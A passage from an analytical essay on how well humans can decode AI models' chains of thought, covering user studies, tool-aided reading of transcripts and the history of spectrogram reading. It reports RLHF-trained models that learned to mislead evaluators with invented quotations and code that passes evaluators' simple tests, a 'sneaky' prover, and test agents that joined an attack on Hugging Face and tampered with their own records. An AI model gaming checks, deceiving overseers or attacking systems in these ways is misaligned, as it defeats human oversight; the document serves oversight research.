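Bhambri and colleagues also recruited their readers online. Their introduction mentions 125 people in five groups, but their results cover 100 people in four. The questions were about which events in a passage happened at the same time. The readers rated DeepSeek-R1's raw text, summaries of it, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, and texts that a program assembled from the relevant facts in the passage. The program's texts got the highest ratings on nearly every statement, including 4.86 out of 5 for helping the reader understand why the model had reached its conclusion. But the program worked from the passage, not from any model's reasoning, so anything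 those 25 readers understood was the solution to the problem, which they mistook for an account of the model.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four language models on each kind of text. Three of them answered most accurately after training on the raw DeepSeek-R1 text, which people had rated worst. The rankings again reversed between readers, in this case people and language models, though learning from a text is not quite the same as decoding it.

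Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how well people find mistakes, a task closer to an overseer's job. They recruited 50 people through class announcements at their own institution and required only that they be adults comfortable reading English. GPT-5 wrote solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, averaging about four steps each, and the experimenters inserted a single error into some of them. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats and, for each format, identified where the error was or said there was none. At the end of the session, participants chose their favorite format.

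| Format | Preferred overall | Saw an error in correct text | Located the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

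The most popular format was the one with a plan, but its readers located fewer than six in ten errors. Plain step-by-step reasoning did best in both error columns. Each format had at most 50 viewings, divided between correct and incorrect versions, so 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to two and five false alarms in 26 viewings, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is much harder to attribute to chance. Still, the comparison is not perfectly even, because Lim and colleagues inserted errors into the factual problems in only two of the formats (smaller questions and templates).

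Here are the five studies side by side.

| Study | Reader | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmons and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, rating for the user or a typical human | Score legibility and coverage from 0 to 4 | 97–100% and 95–99% of the maximum |
| Levy and colleagues | 80 online participants with degrees | Pick the sentence that influenced a later one | 29% right, against 25% by chance |
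| Bhambri and colleagues | 100 online participants | Rate one of four kinds of text | 3.46 out of 5 for understanding the raw text, 4.27 to 4.56 for the others |
| Lim and colleagues | 50 people recruited in class | Locate an inserted error | 52–96% located, depending on the format |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Two small language models | Finish a problem from part of a larger model's reasoning | Most accurate of 12 models came 11th |

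DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the text in four of the five. Gemini rated its reasoning 99.2% legible, and online raters gave it 3.46 out of 5 for comprehension. Its reasoning ranked third best out of 12 for small models, and it led to a score of 37.8% on a test where guessing gives 25%. The tasks and problems differ as well as the readers, so these results don't contradict one another, but a person who had seen only one of them would get the wrong idea of how readable DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is.

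None of the three studies with human participants reports training its readers or varying the aids they could use, so they all measure decodability at first sight. Only Levy and colleagues asked about something a reader cannot check on the page. A person can find an inserted error from the text alone, without learning anything about the private state of the system that wrote it.

### Weak readers and missing information

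A low score can mean that the text lacked the relevant information, in which case only a different text would help. It can also mean that the reader could not use the information in the text, and then practice, a tool or a more capable reader might help.

The texts that Emmons and colleagues damaged show both kinds of trouble. One of their encodings was Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols by a fixed rule. Anyone who knows the rule can reverse it, so no content is lost, and a reader who can't decode the text is the wrong reader for it. Deleting a paragraph, however, loses whatever only that paragraph contained. Coverage is supposed to detect missing content even when the reader can't read the text, which is why the German solution keeps its coverage score of 4. But what counts as missing depends partly on the reader, since a chemist who can work out a deleted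 step herself doesn't need it.

When experimenters insert an error themselves, they know that the information is in the text. The people who failed to find the mistake in a plan-first solution therefore failed because of their own limits or because the format made it harder to find. Levy and colleagues could not be sure that the information was in the text. A sentence as empty as "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" may matter because of some habit the model picked up in training, and the text may contain no sign of that habit.

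Du and colleagues examined a closely related question, how much the text of a chain of thought reveals about which steps are important. They defined a step's importance as the change it makes to the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. To estimate this, they restarted the model 50 times from each point in the chain and counted how often it reached the same answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that chance by more than ten percentage points. In their main test, 1.8% of steps were consequential.

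They then asked language models to predict each step's importance from the text, and scored how well the predictions ranked the steps. The score is 1 if every consequential step ranks above all the others, and about 0.02 if the order is random. Even a perfect reader could not expect to score 1, because 50 restarts give only a rough estimate of a step's importance. They estimated the highest achievable score at around 0.6 by using half of the restarts to predict the labels from the other half. The best untrained reader, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of that.

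Du and colleagues then trained the readers on examples whose importance was known, which should help if a reader had merely not learned what to look for. For chains of thought that ended in a wrong answer, scores rose to between 0.28 and 0.30, or about half the ceiling. For those that ended in a correct answer, the trained readers scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against ceilings of 0.51 to 0.64. A reader with 27 billion parameters did hardly any better than one with 1.7 billion. Du and colleagues conclude that the text of a correct solution may contain little usable information about which steps mattered.

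That is the most natural interpretation of the results, but not the only one. The success with wrong answers may come partly from an easy shortcut, as the researchers point out. In wrong solutions, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which any reader can spot. The failure with correct answers may be partly due to too little training. The data came from five sets of 30 problems, with ten solutions per problem, and the readers trained on 80% of these, or roughly 1,200 solutions. As with the lamp and its 20 switches, a reader may make little progress until it has seen enough examples. If a larger reader does no better, that suggests size was not the obstacle, but ten times as many examples might still have helped.

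In a sense, the information was also never missing, because a step's importance depends only on the text so far and on the model that continues it. The trained readers lacked that model, but someone who has it can run it again from each point, as Du and colleagues did, and recover the importance as precisely as she likes. Mutual information assumes an unlimited reader who knows every code, so it would be as high as possible.

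They give an example of why this matters so much. Suppose a strong model is evaluating a long logical expression and would reach the right result from any point in its working. A step that works out one part of the expression is logically necessary, yet its importance is zero, because the model would have reached the result without it. A reader can see that the step is necessary. But how reliably this particular model would have succeeded without the step is a fact about the model that isn't on the page, so a human reader would lack it too.

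If a robot shows a circle whatever its plan, all four plans produce the same screen, and a reader cannot tell them apart even with more practice, more computing power or a copy of the display program. Information is certainly missing when the same text, in the same circumstances, goes with different private states. This is easy to check with four symbols, but a long chain of thought almost never occurs twice, so researchers usually have to improve the reader and see whether the score goes up. If it does, the information was there all along; otherwise, they have learned only that those readers could not extract it. That is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how hard the researchers tried.

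The 29% in the study by Levy and colleagues comes from participants who read the texts without practice. No one has measured what they would score after a few hundred similar questions with the right answers shown. The 20.9% on Qwen's text is perhaps the best reason to run that experiment, because people who score reliably below chance are picking up something from the text, even if they draw the wrong conclusion from it.

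## How time and tools change what a reader can decode

A person may misread a text in the first forty seconds but understand it after ten minutes. Decodability therefore makes more sense as a curve of the reader's gain from reading against time than as a single number. A search box or a summary can raise the whole curve. But some tools raise it by replacing the person's own reading, and the score then reflects the tool's ability at least as much as the person's.

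### The curve

Write A(t) for the share of questions a reader gets right when she has the representation and t minutes for each one, and B(t) for the share she gets right in the same time without it. With accuracy as the payoff, her decodability at t minutes is

D(t) = A(t) − B(t).

The reader needs the same time in both conditions because people can often work out the answer without the text. In the perimeter problem, a reader who knows Pythagoras' theorem might take 20 seconds to find "30 cm" in the model's chain of thought and 90 seconds to calculate it. With 30 seconds, the text raises her accuracy by nearly 100 percentage points. With two minutes, it adds nothing, because she is right with or without it. Decodability can therefore fall as time increases, even if accuracy doesn't. Nobody can work out the robot's plan from a blank card, however long they think, so B(t) stays at 25%.

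No reader has time for most of a very long text. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Someone with one hour can read 2% of it. If a single sentence reveals a plan and she doesn't know where to look, she has a 2% chance of reading that sentence. If ten sentences scattered at random each reveal it, her chance of reading at least one is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). These figures assume that she reads a machine's reasoning as fast as ordinary prose and recognises the sentence when she sees it, so they tend to overstate her chances.

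### Time taken and time allowed

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) recorded both accuracy and time in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*. They gave 50 undergraduate computer science students short functions in JavaScript or Python, each with an input, and asked what the output would be. The original functions had fewer than 15 lines. The students had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions. They could use pencil and paper, but they couldn't run the code or use a search engine or language model.

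Some students saw a function as its programmer wrote it, and others saw a version that changed the variable names, the order in which the steps appeared (the control flow), or both. Every version gave the same output for the same input, so a reader with unlimited time could have answered from any of them.

| Version of the code | JavaScript, correct | Python, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3% | 37.5% |
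| Meaningless names | 21.3% | 52.5% |
| Misleading names | 26.2% | 50.0% |
| Rearranged control flow | 25.8% | 42.6% |
| Meaningless names and rearranged control flow | 15.9% | 48.2% |

Across both languages, accuracy fell from 40.5% for the original code to 31.1% for the most heavily disguised code. That gap is about one and a half standard errors, and in Python the students did better with the disguised code, so the disguise may have had little effect on accuracy overall. But the average time per question rose from 140 seconds to around 200 seconds for the disguised versions. A difficult text can slow readers down, cause them to make mistakes, or both, so an experimenter who counts only mistakes may miss most of the effect.

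The students who took longest were not the most accurate. In Python with rearranged control flow, 20% of the fastest answers were right, compared with 64% of the slow ones and 33% of the very slow ones. On the most heavily disguised JavaScript, accuracy rose from 16% for the fastest answers to 25% in the middle of the range, then fell sharply for slower answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that moderate deliberation works best on difficult code, while very long times often indicate confusion. The individual percentages are imprecise because there were only about 60 answers for each version of the code in each language, or about a dozen in each of the five speed groups.

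These results are also hard to turn into a curve of the kind defined above, because the students decided for themselves when to stop. The results therefore relate accuracy to time *taken*, whereas D(t) depends on time *allowed*. Accuracy can fall with time taken even when it rises with time allowed. Suppose students finish half of the functions in one minute and get 80% of them right, but take five minutes on the other half and get 30% right. A plot of accuracy against time taken falls from 80% to 30%. If the experimenter sets a limit of one minute, the students still get 80% of the easy functions right but have no answer to the hard ones, so their overall accuracy is 40%. With a limit of five minutes, it rises to 55%.

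Measuring D(t) properly would require assigning time limits at random. The 75-minute session limit was probably not a substitute, because at these average times a student would have finished 12 questions in about 37 minutes.

Correct answers tended to be quicker than wrong ones with most versions of the code, presumably because fluent programmers are both fast and accurate, but they were slower in both languages when the names were misleading. Someone who believes the names can answer at once and be wrong, while someone who traces what the variables do needs longer to find out that the names are false. A chain of thought in fluent English may be more like code with misleading names than code with meaningless ones. If so, readers may do worst in their first minute, when they still take the words at face value.

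### Models fitted to a hurried reader

Time limits matter in another way when developers use people's judgements to train a model. Two 2024 studies, done with models that are now old, show this best.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model on grade-school mathematics by rewarding only correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

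They then tried a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, played one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned the most reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated likely to be correct. In the "sneaky" role, it earned the most for wrong solutions that the verifier rated likely to be correct. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest sneaky ones.

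In the main human test, 75 people judged a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. They again had 45 seconds for each, without scratch paper, calculators or the internet, and the instructions warned that they might not have time to read everything. To limit the effect of practice, they weren't told whether their judgements were right and worked for no more than four hours. Kirchner and colleagues removed four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements. The judgements became faster and more accurate over the rounds of the game. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the untrained model's. The helpful prover's solutions were correct much more often than the untrained model's, but less often than those of the model trained only for correctness.

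The paper also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This result comes from a pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit, which the researchers call potentially flawed. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so their accuracy may have changed through practice or fatigue.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on human approval. It rewards a model for answers that a stand-in for human judges scores highly. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and were shown a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it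 and write tests. The researchers compared judgements of each model's output before and after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, imitating judges of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, imitating users who compare chatbots | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
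| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised people's approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the outputs more correct. In the first row, readers who had seen the argument chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. An evaluator had three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of a passage, and some of that time went to reading the argument. She therefore had to take many of the argument's claims about the passage on trust. After training, the model argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with selective or invented quotations.

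The programming task is the clearest case of a model fitted to a particular reader. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that evaluators wrote in the main experiment, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators worked at least as hard on them, spending 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 for the untrained model's, and writing slightly more tests.

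The judges whom the reward imitated in the first row had no time limit, so time pressure can't explain all of this. More generally, the reward reflected the reader's shortcuts, and hurry is one common reason for taking them. A model trained on a hurried reader's approval is fitted to that reader, so her approval is no longer good evidence that she has understood. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, it misled people far less often.

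Kirchner and colleagues also fitted their model to a weak reader, and people benefited. The difference is that they knew the correct answers, so they could give the helpful prover its full reward for a convincing answer only when the answer was also correct. Rewards can't be tied to correctness in this way for a goal that nobody can check.

Neither study varied the time limit, so we do not know whether evaluators with an hour would have recognized that the arguments were misleading. In both studies, evaluators judged only whether an output was correct. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a person can check this without knowing how the model reasoned.

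### Tools that help a person read

The "typical, unaided human" of Emmons and colleagues is rare outside experiments, since most people who read a model's written reasoning professionally have at least a search function. The simplest tools change only how the text looks.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed each of 125 undergraduates ten solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. They had no time limit.

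| Format | Right verdict | Wrong step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text in coloured steps, one at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph of the quantities and operations | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The verdicts are less impressive than they look, because a student who called every solution incorrect would have scored 90%. Locating the wrong step is a safer measure, and here the graph beat plain text by 19 percentage points. The differences in time between formats were small and could easily be chance. (The paper prints the same overall test statistic for verdicts, locations and times, which must be a copying error, but the separate comparisons between formats support the gain in accuracy.)

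When readers spend about a minute on each solution, a better layout puts them higher on the curve with the same material. We cannot tell which part of the layout was responsible, because all three new formats had colour coding and a summary of the numbers in the problem, and plain text had neither.

A search engine gives readers knowledge they lack, but it seems to be a poor substitute for expertise. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives human results for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and could use the web freely. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed.

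GPQA is a harsh test of searching, because its question writers aimed for questions that a web search would not answer. Its non-experts also had no chain of thought to read. A non-expert with a search engine and a worked solution might well do better, because a term like "kinetic enolate" is easier to look up than to think of. But she would still have to judge whether the next step follows, and half an hour of searching gave GPQA's non-experts little of that ability.

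Access to the system is also a tool. Someone with only a transcript is limited to reading it. Someone who can run the model can delete a sentence and see whether the answer changes, and someone with the training data can look for the source of a habit. This matters when auditing a model for objectives it does not reveal, the problem that *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) addresses. If a team with more access finds more than another team, the reason could be the access or the people. Assigning access at random would help separate these explanations, as would having one team work from the transcript alone before giving it the model.

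### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they tried to find out what the agents did and why. They are exceptionally well-qualified readers, since two work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

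They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If each had contained only one million, reading them all would have taken 65,000 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, enough to read between three and four transcripts of that length.

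The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, which worked as a set of agents that often managed other agents. They used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and by the last visit OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, 1.3 billion tokens would take just over three minutes. The agents picked out a few passages for the investigators to read themselves. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take one person about 27 hours to read at 400 words a page.

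Wijk and colleagues say these agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when making a draft figure, and no one noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. Around 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they found no case of this. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI help.

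Going back to the original text did not always settle a question, because the messages and snippets of reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" to mean a phase in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. In the published paraphrases of chains of thought, angle brackets mark the parts whose meaning they remained unsure of. The investigators also could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

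A score for "expert readers" from an investigation like this would therefore measure what three experts could decode with one language model, six days and $400,000. The score could be quite different if any of these changed. Someone who reads the published account has less to work with than the experts did, because OpenAI limited it to thirty snippets of raw reasoning and the rest are paraphrases.

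### When the person reads only the tool's report

A person using a tool may be reading the transcript with the tool's help (aided reading) or reading only the tool's report (delegated reading). One test is whether she could notice a change to the transcript that left the tool's output the same. If she couldn't, her reading is delegated.

Highlighting passes the test as long as the reader can still see the original words, but a summary fails it. The technician's printed label "fetch" under the robot's triangle also fails, because the visitor would believe the label whatever the symbol was. Her two bits are real, but she would lose them if the technician started making labels up.

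A redrawn text counts as aided reading only if someone has checked that it keeps whatever the reader is looking for. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students saw graphs drawn by a language model instead of the original text. The comparison was fair because the researchers made sure the inserted error appeared in every format. If a model redrew its own reasoning as a graph and corrected a mistake without flagging it, even a careful student would find nothing wrong.

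If a search tool returns a passage in which the model plans to cheat, the person using it can read the passage and judge for herself. If it returns nothing, she has to trust that the tool missed nothing. Suppose a tool finds 80% of the incriminating passages and the person recognises 95% of those it shows her. Together they catch 76%, and even a reader who recognised every passage she was shown would catch only 80%. The METR and Redwood investigators ran into this limit. An automated search for signs that agents had tampered with their own records flagged 96 transcripts, and the investigators know of several cases it missed.

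A reader who relies on a tool can regain some independence from it by reading a random sample of the passages it did not select. A million-token transcript divides into about 1,500 passages of 500 words. Reading 300 of them takes ten hours, and if she finds nothing, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passages contain what she is looking for. This is good evidence against a habit that would show up throughout the transcript, but weak evidence against a plan that might appear in only one passage, since 1% of 1,500 is 15 passages.

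A person can also move from aided to delegated reading without choosing to. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could both read and test the code. As the code became harder to follow, they had to rely on the tests, which the model had learned to pass. Time pressure has much the same effect, since checking a summary against the original can take longer than reading the original.

An experimenter can measure how much a reader relies on a tool by scoring the tool alone, the reader alone, and the two together. If the pair does no better than the tool, the reader is adding nothing, however closely she follows along. Planting errors in the tool's report and counting how many she corrects would be even more informative. If she corrects 90 out of 100, she is still reading the transcript, but if she corrects only five, she has effectively left the decoding to the tool. The experimenter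 should then report the decodability score as the tool's.

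## How practice made speech spectrograms readable

Teachers of early reading define "decodable" relative to the reader. A decodable text consists almost entirely of words that a child can sound out using the letter sounds she has been taught. If she has been taught s, a, t, p, i and n, then "Pat sat in a tin" is decodable for her, but "Josh fell off the chair" is not. A year later she may be able to read both.

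Adults who meet an unfamiliar code are much like the child, except that there may be no lessons, and nobody may know whether lessons would work. Speech spectrograms, pictures of the sound of speech, were such a code for about thirty years. Speech experts read them badly, and some researchers argued that no amount of practice would help. Then the speech scientist Victor Zue practised for more than 2,000 hours and learned to read them.

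### What a spectrogram shows

A spectrogram plots time horizontally and frequency vertically, with darker patches where there is more sound energy. In the 1940s, Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the machine that draws spectrograms, and researchers there hoped that deaf people could use it to see speech. In a decodability measurement, the spectrogram is the representation, and the private state is the string of phonemes (consonants and vowels) that the speaker produced.

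In *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading*, Lamel (1988) identifies a word step by step from its spectrogram. The word begins with a burst of energy, and the vocal cords start to vibrate about 90 milliseconds later. A delay that long suggests p, t or k rather than b, d or g. The burst has two concentrations of energy, which is typical of a sound made at the back of the mouth, so the first phoneme is k. A vowel follows, then a nasal sound that is probably n but could be m. Next, strong noise above 4,000 hertz means s or z. Lamel ends with a short list of candidates for each position, and "consequence" is the only word in a 20,000-word dictionary that fits.

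The two k sounds in the word look different. The second burst is lower in frequency because the speaker is already rounding her lips for the w that follows. Because of this overlap between neighbouring phonemes, called coarticulation, a reader can't simply learn what a k looks like.

It also means that some phonemes have no separate section of the spectrogram. In *Seeking a Reading Machine for the Blind and Discovering the Speech Code*, Shankweiler and Fowler describe how the psychologist Alvin Liberman discovered this at Haskins Laboratories, then a small research institute in New York. He pulled a spectrogram of the sentence "Never kill a snake with your bare hands" back and forth through a machine that turned spectrograms back into sound, looking for the l in "kill". No section sounded like an l, although he could have cut the letter out of the printed word.

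### The argument that nobody could learn

The first people to study spectrograms learned them a word at a time. According to Gabrys's *Difficulty in Learning to Read Speech Spectrograms*, trainees in the 1940s learned about four words an hour from a single speaker, and the rate did not improve with practice, so the words they knew did not help them learn new ones. At that rate, a vocabulary of 20,000 words would take 5,000 hours.

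In 1968, Liberman and three colleagues published an explanation of why spectrograms are hard to read. Liberman (1980) summarises the theory behind it in *This Week's Citation Classic*. A single feature of the sound carries information about several successive phonemes, and each phoneme's features change with its neighbours, so a listener needs a special decoder to recover the phonemes. Hearing has such a decoder, but Liberman and his colleagues claimed in the 1968 article, in a line that Gabrys quotes, that "no amount of training" would produce one for vision.

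The next experiments seemed to support this. In 1973, Klatt and Stevens reported that two speech researchers had correctly labelled only 33% of the segments in 19 sentences, or 73% if partly correct labels counted. A year later, Svensson reported an average of 38% for 14 readers of Swedish nonsense sentences, with individual scores from 22% to 51%. Lamel, who collected these results, notes that most such readers knew speech acoustics well, but few early reports included how much they had practised on spectrograms. Klatt and Stevens had also made the task harder by sliding a 300-millisecond window along each sentence, which kept readers from guessing whole words but also from comparing sounds in different parts of the sentence.

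The spectrograms contained enough information to identify the words, so missing information could not explain the low scores. When the Haskins researchers turned spectrograms of natural speech back into sound, listeners could understand it. They could usually also understand speech produced from simplified, hand-painted copies. Nobody knew, however, whether a person could identify the words by looking at a spectrogram.

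### Zue's score

Zue studied spectrograms for an hour a day over several years. Lamel gives the total as 2,000 hours in her text and 2,500 to 3,000 in a table. In the main test, he labelled 499 segments in 23 sentences spoken by two men, without knowing what the sentences were. He could give up to three labels for each segment. Three phoneticians had transcribed the same sentences, and the experimenters counted a segment as correct if any of Zue's labels matched any of the phoneticians'. He scored 85%, and his agreement with the phoneticians was between 80% and 90% under other scoring methods. The phoneticians agreed with one another 85% of the time.

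The 85% figures for reading and listening measure different things, because Zue had up to three tries at each segment. His first choice was right 67% of the time, which is still a high score for pictures that many researchers considered unreadable. English has about 40 phonemes, so someone labelling segments at random would be right about one time in forty.

He read slowly, though. In another experiment, he labelled 11 sentences as fast as he could in a single pass from left to right. With practice, his time per segment fell from about 12 seconds to about 3, and his faster readings were no less accurate than his slower ones. Even at the faster speed, he would need half a minute to read the ten phonemes of "consequence", which takes about a second to hear. When he knew the phrase surrounding each word, he named 21 of 25 words correctly at the first attempt.

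Gabrys concludes that Zue proved the 1968 claim wrong, but that its explanation of the difficulty may have been right, because much of Zue's skill is knowing how neighbouring phonemes change each other's appearance. A defender of the claim could add that Liberman didn't have in mind a decoder who needs half a minute of careful inference, since listeners recognise phonemes without effort. That would defend the theory of hearing, but not the prediction that matters here, that people cannot recover phonemes from a spectrogram.

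### Readers with less practice

While teaching a university course, Zue gave five graduate students about ten hours of training in reading spectrograms. Stephanie Seneff, a researcher at MIT, later labelled 49 sentences herself and discussed each with Zue afterwards. The table compares only first choices, using figures that Lamel collected.

| Reader | Practice with spectrograms | First choice correct |
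|---|---|---|
| Two speech researchers (Klatt and Stevens) | Not stated | 33% |
| Five graduate students | 10 hours | 51% |
| Seneff | 30–40 hours | 64% |
| Zue | 2,500–3,000 hours | 67% |

Seneff came within three percentage points of Zue with less than 2% of his practice, and her score rose from 60% to 69% as she practised. The comparison is rough, because her sentences came from one speaker and his from two, and the answer keys may have differed. The students' figure probably comes from labelling the sentences as a group. With three choices, the students reached about 80%, close to Zue's 85%, so the more generous scoring hides most of the difference between ten hours of practice and several thousand.

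Zue must have spent much of his time discovering what to look for, which he could then tell other people. A reader's training exposure therefore includes who taught her as well as how many hours she practiced. Forty hours with someone who already knows what to look for may teach a reader more than hundreds of hours alone.

Greene, Pisoni and Carrell tested people with no background in phonetics. Their 1983 paper, *Identification of speech spectrograms*, compared naive observers with trained ones. In a study published the following year, they taught eight naive people to recognise pictures of 50 words by one speaker, adding four words at a time. After 22 hours, the learners identified 95% of the words they had trained on, 91% when the same speaker recorded the words again, and 76% when the speaker was new. Gabrys describes the 91% as a score on a new list of words, but Lamel lists it as a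 score on new recordings of the old ones. After about 13 sessions, the learners picked up new words with few errors, so unlike the trainees of the 1940s, they had learned something that helped them learn new words.

Recognising one of 50 known words is much easier than labelling arbitrary speech. In a separate 1983 study, ten people took a 27-hour course over one week and then correctly labelled 40% of the phonemes in 50 words.

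Lamel ran the most demanding test. Her five readers had to identify a single consonant, which in most of the tests was b, d, g, p, t or k. Each picture showed only that consonant and the sounds next to it, so the readers could not identify it by guessing the word. The 615 pictures came from 299 speakers, whereas earlier studies had mostly used between one and five speakers. One reader had more than 3,000 hours of experience and the others had 300 to 700.

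Average scores ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on where in a syllable the consonant came and what surrounded it. Guessing among the six consonants would give 17%. Lamel had included extra consonants that listeners had misheard. Without these, readers identified 84% of consonants at the start of a syllable, and people who listened to the same fragments identified 96%. With the misheard consonants included, individual readers' scores for the start of a syllable ranged from 68% to 83%, so Zue was not the only person with this skill.

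The readers also had some idea of when they might be wrong. They were right 85% of the time when they gave a single answer, but their first choice was right 67.5% of the time when they offered alternatives. Levy and colleagues found no such awareness in their readers, who had not practised.

Readers misidentified 35 consonants that every listener had heard correctly. In 22 of these cases, Lamel thought the reader's answer was reasonable even though she knew the right one. More practice on the same pictures might not have fixed those errors. In two of her examples, a different kind of spectrogram, based on a model of human hearing, makes the deciding feature easier to see.

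### What one reader can prove

D_r(N) is the decodability that reader *r* reaches after N hours of practice, and d is the minimum level that counts as reading. A code is readable if D_r(N) ≥ d for some reader and some N, and unreadable if D_r(N) < d for every reader and every N. One successful reader is therefore enough to show that a code is readable, but no number of failures can show that it is unreadable, because someone who fails after ten hours might succeed after 2,000, or with a better teacher. This also applies to codes that AI systems invent.

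Proving a code unreadable requires a different kind of evidence. One can show that the information is missing, as when the delivery robot displays a circle whatever its plan. One can also identify a limit that applies to every human reader, such as how many sounds the ear can distinguish in a second. Liberman and his colleagues wrongly inferred that the eye had such a limit from a theory of how people hear speech.

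A single success needs careful checking, because the reader may be getting the answer some other way. When the Haskins researchers tested sound codes for blind readers, one sighted participant who did far better than everyone else turned out to be peeking under her goggles. In spectrogram reading, a reader might identify a few phonemes and guess the rest of the word, but Lamel's use of isolated consonants makes that impossible.

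In *Acoustic-Phonetic Knowledge Representation*, Zue argues from the experiments that the speech signal contains a great deal of phonetic information, that rules can extract it, and that speech recognition software could therefore do much better. One good reader was enough for this argument, because information that one person can find in a spectrogram is also there for a program to find.

His success is much weaker evidence of how many people could learn. Lamel chose only readers who had taught MIT's one-week spectrogram course at least three times, which excludes anyone who tried to learn and gave up. Their scores therefore show only how well successful students can read spectrograms.

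It also does not show that learning to read spectrograms is worth the time. A skill that takes 2,000 hours to acquire and then half a minute per word is useless to a deaf person who wants to follow a conversation. It may still be worthwhile for a laboratory that needs one person to examine a few recordings closely, since 2,000 hours is about a year of full-time work and 40 hours is a week.

### Sound alphabets for blind readers

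Haskins Laboratories came to study speech after failing at a practical task. In 1944, a US government committee asked it to help develop a machine that would read ordinary print to blinded veterans. Shankweiler and Fowler explain that the researchers expected people to learn almost any set of distinct sounds that stood for letters, much as they learn a printed alphabet.

The Optophone, invented in 1912, already worked on this principle. It scanned a line of print with five spots of light, each paired with a musical tone that sounded when the spot crossed ink, so each letter became a short sequence of chords. Most users read fewer than five words a minute even after much practice, and a, e, o and c were especially hard to tell apart because their similar shapes produced similar sounds. One blind woman, who demonstrated the machine for many years, could read as many as 60 words a minute, compared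 with 200 to 300 for sighted adults reading print. Like Zue, she showed that the code was readable, but hardly anybody else came near her speed.

The Haskins researchers tried a variety of other sounds, and their participants managed between 4 and 10 words a minute. The project's leader thought a practical machine needed to reach 100. Speeding up the sounds did not help because they merged into one another, which also made what people had learned at a slow speed useless at a faster one.

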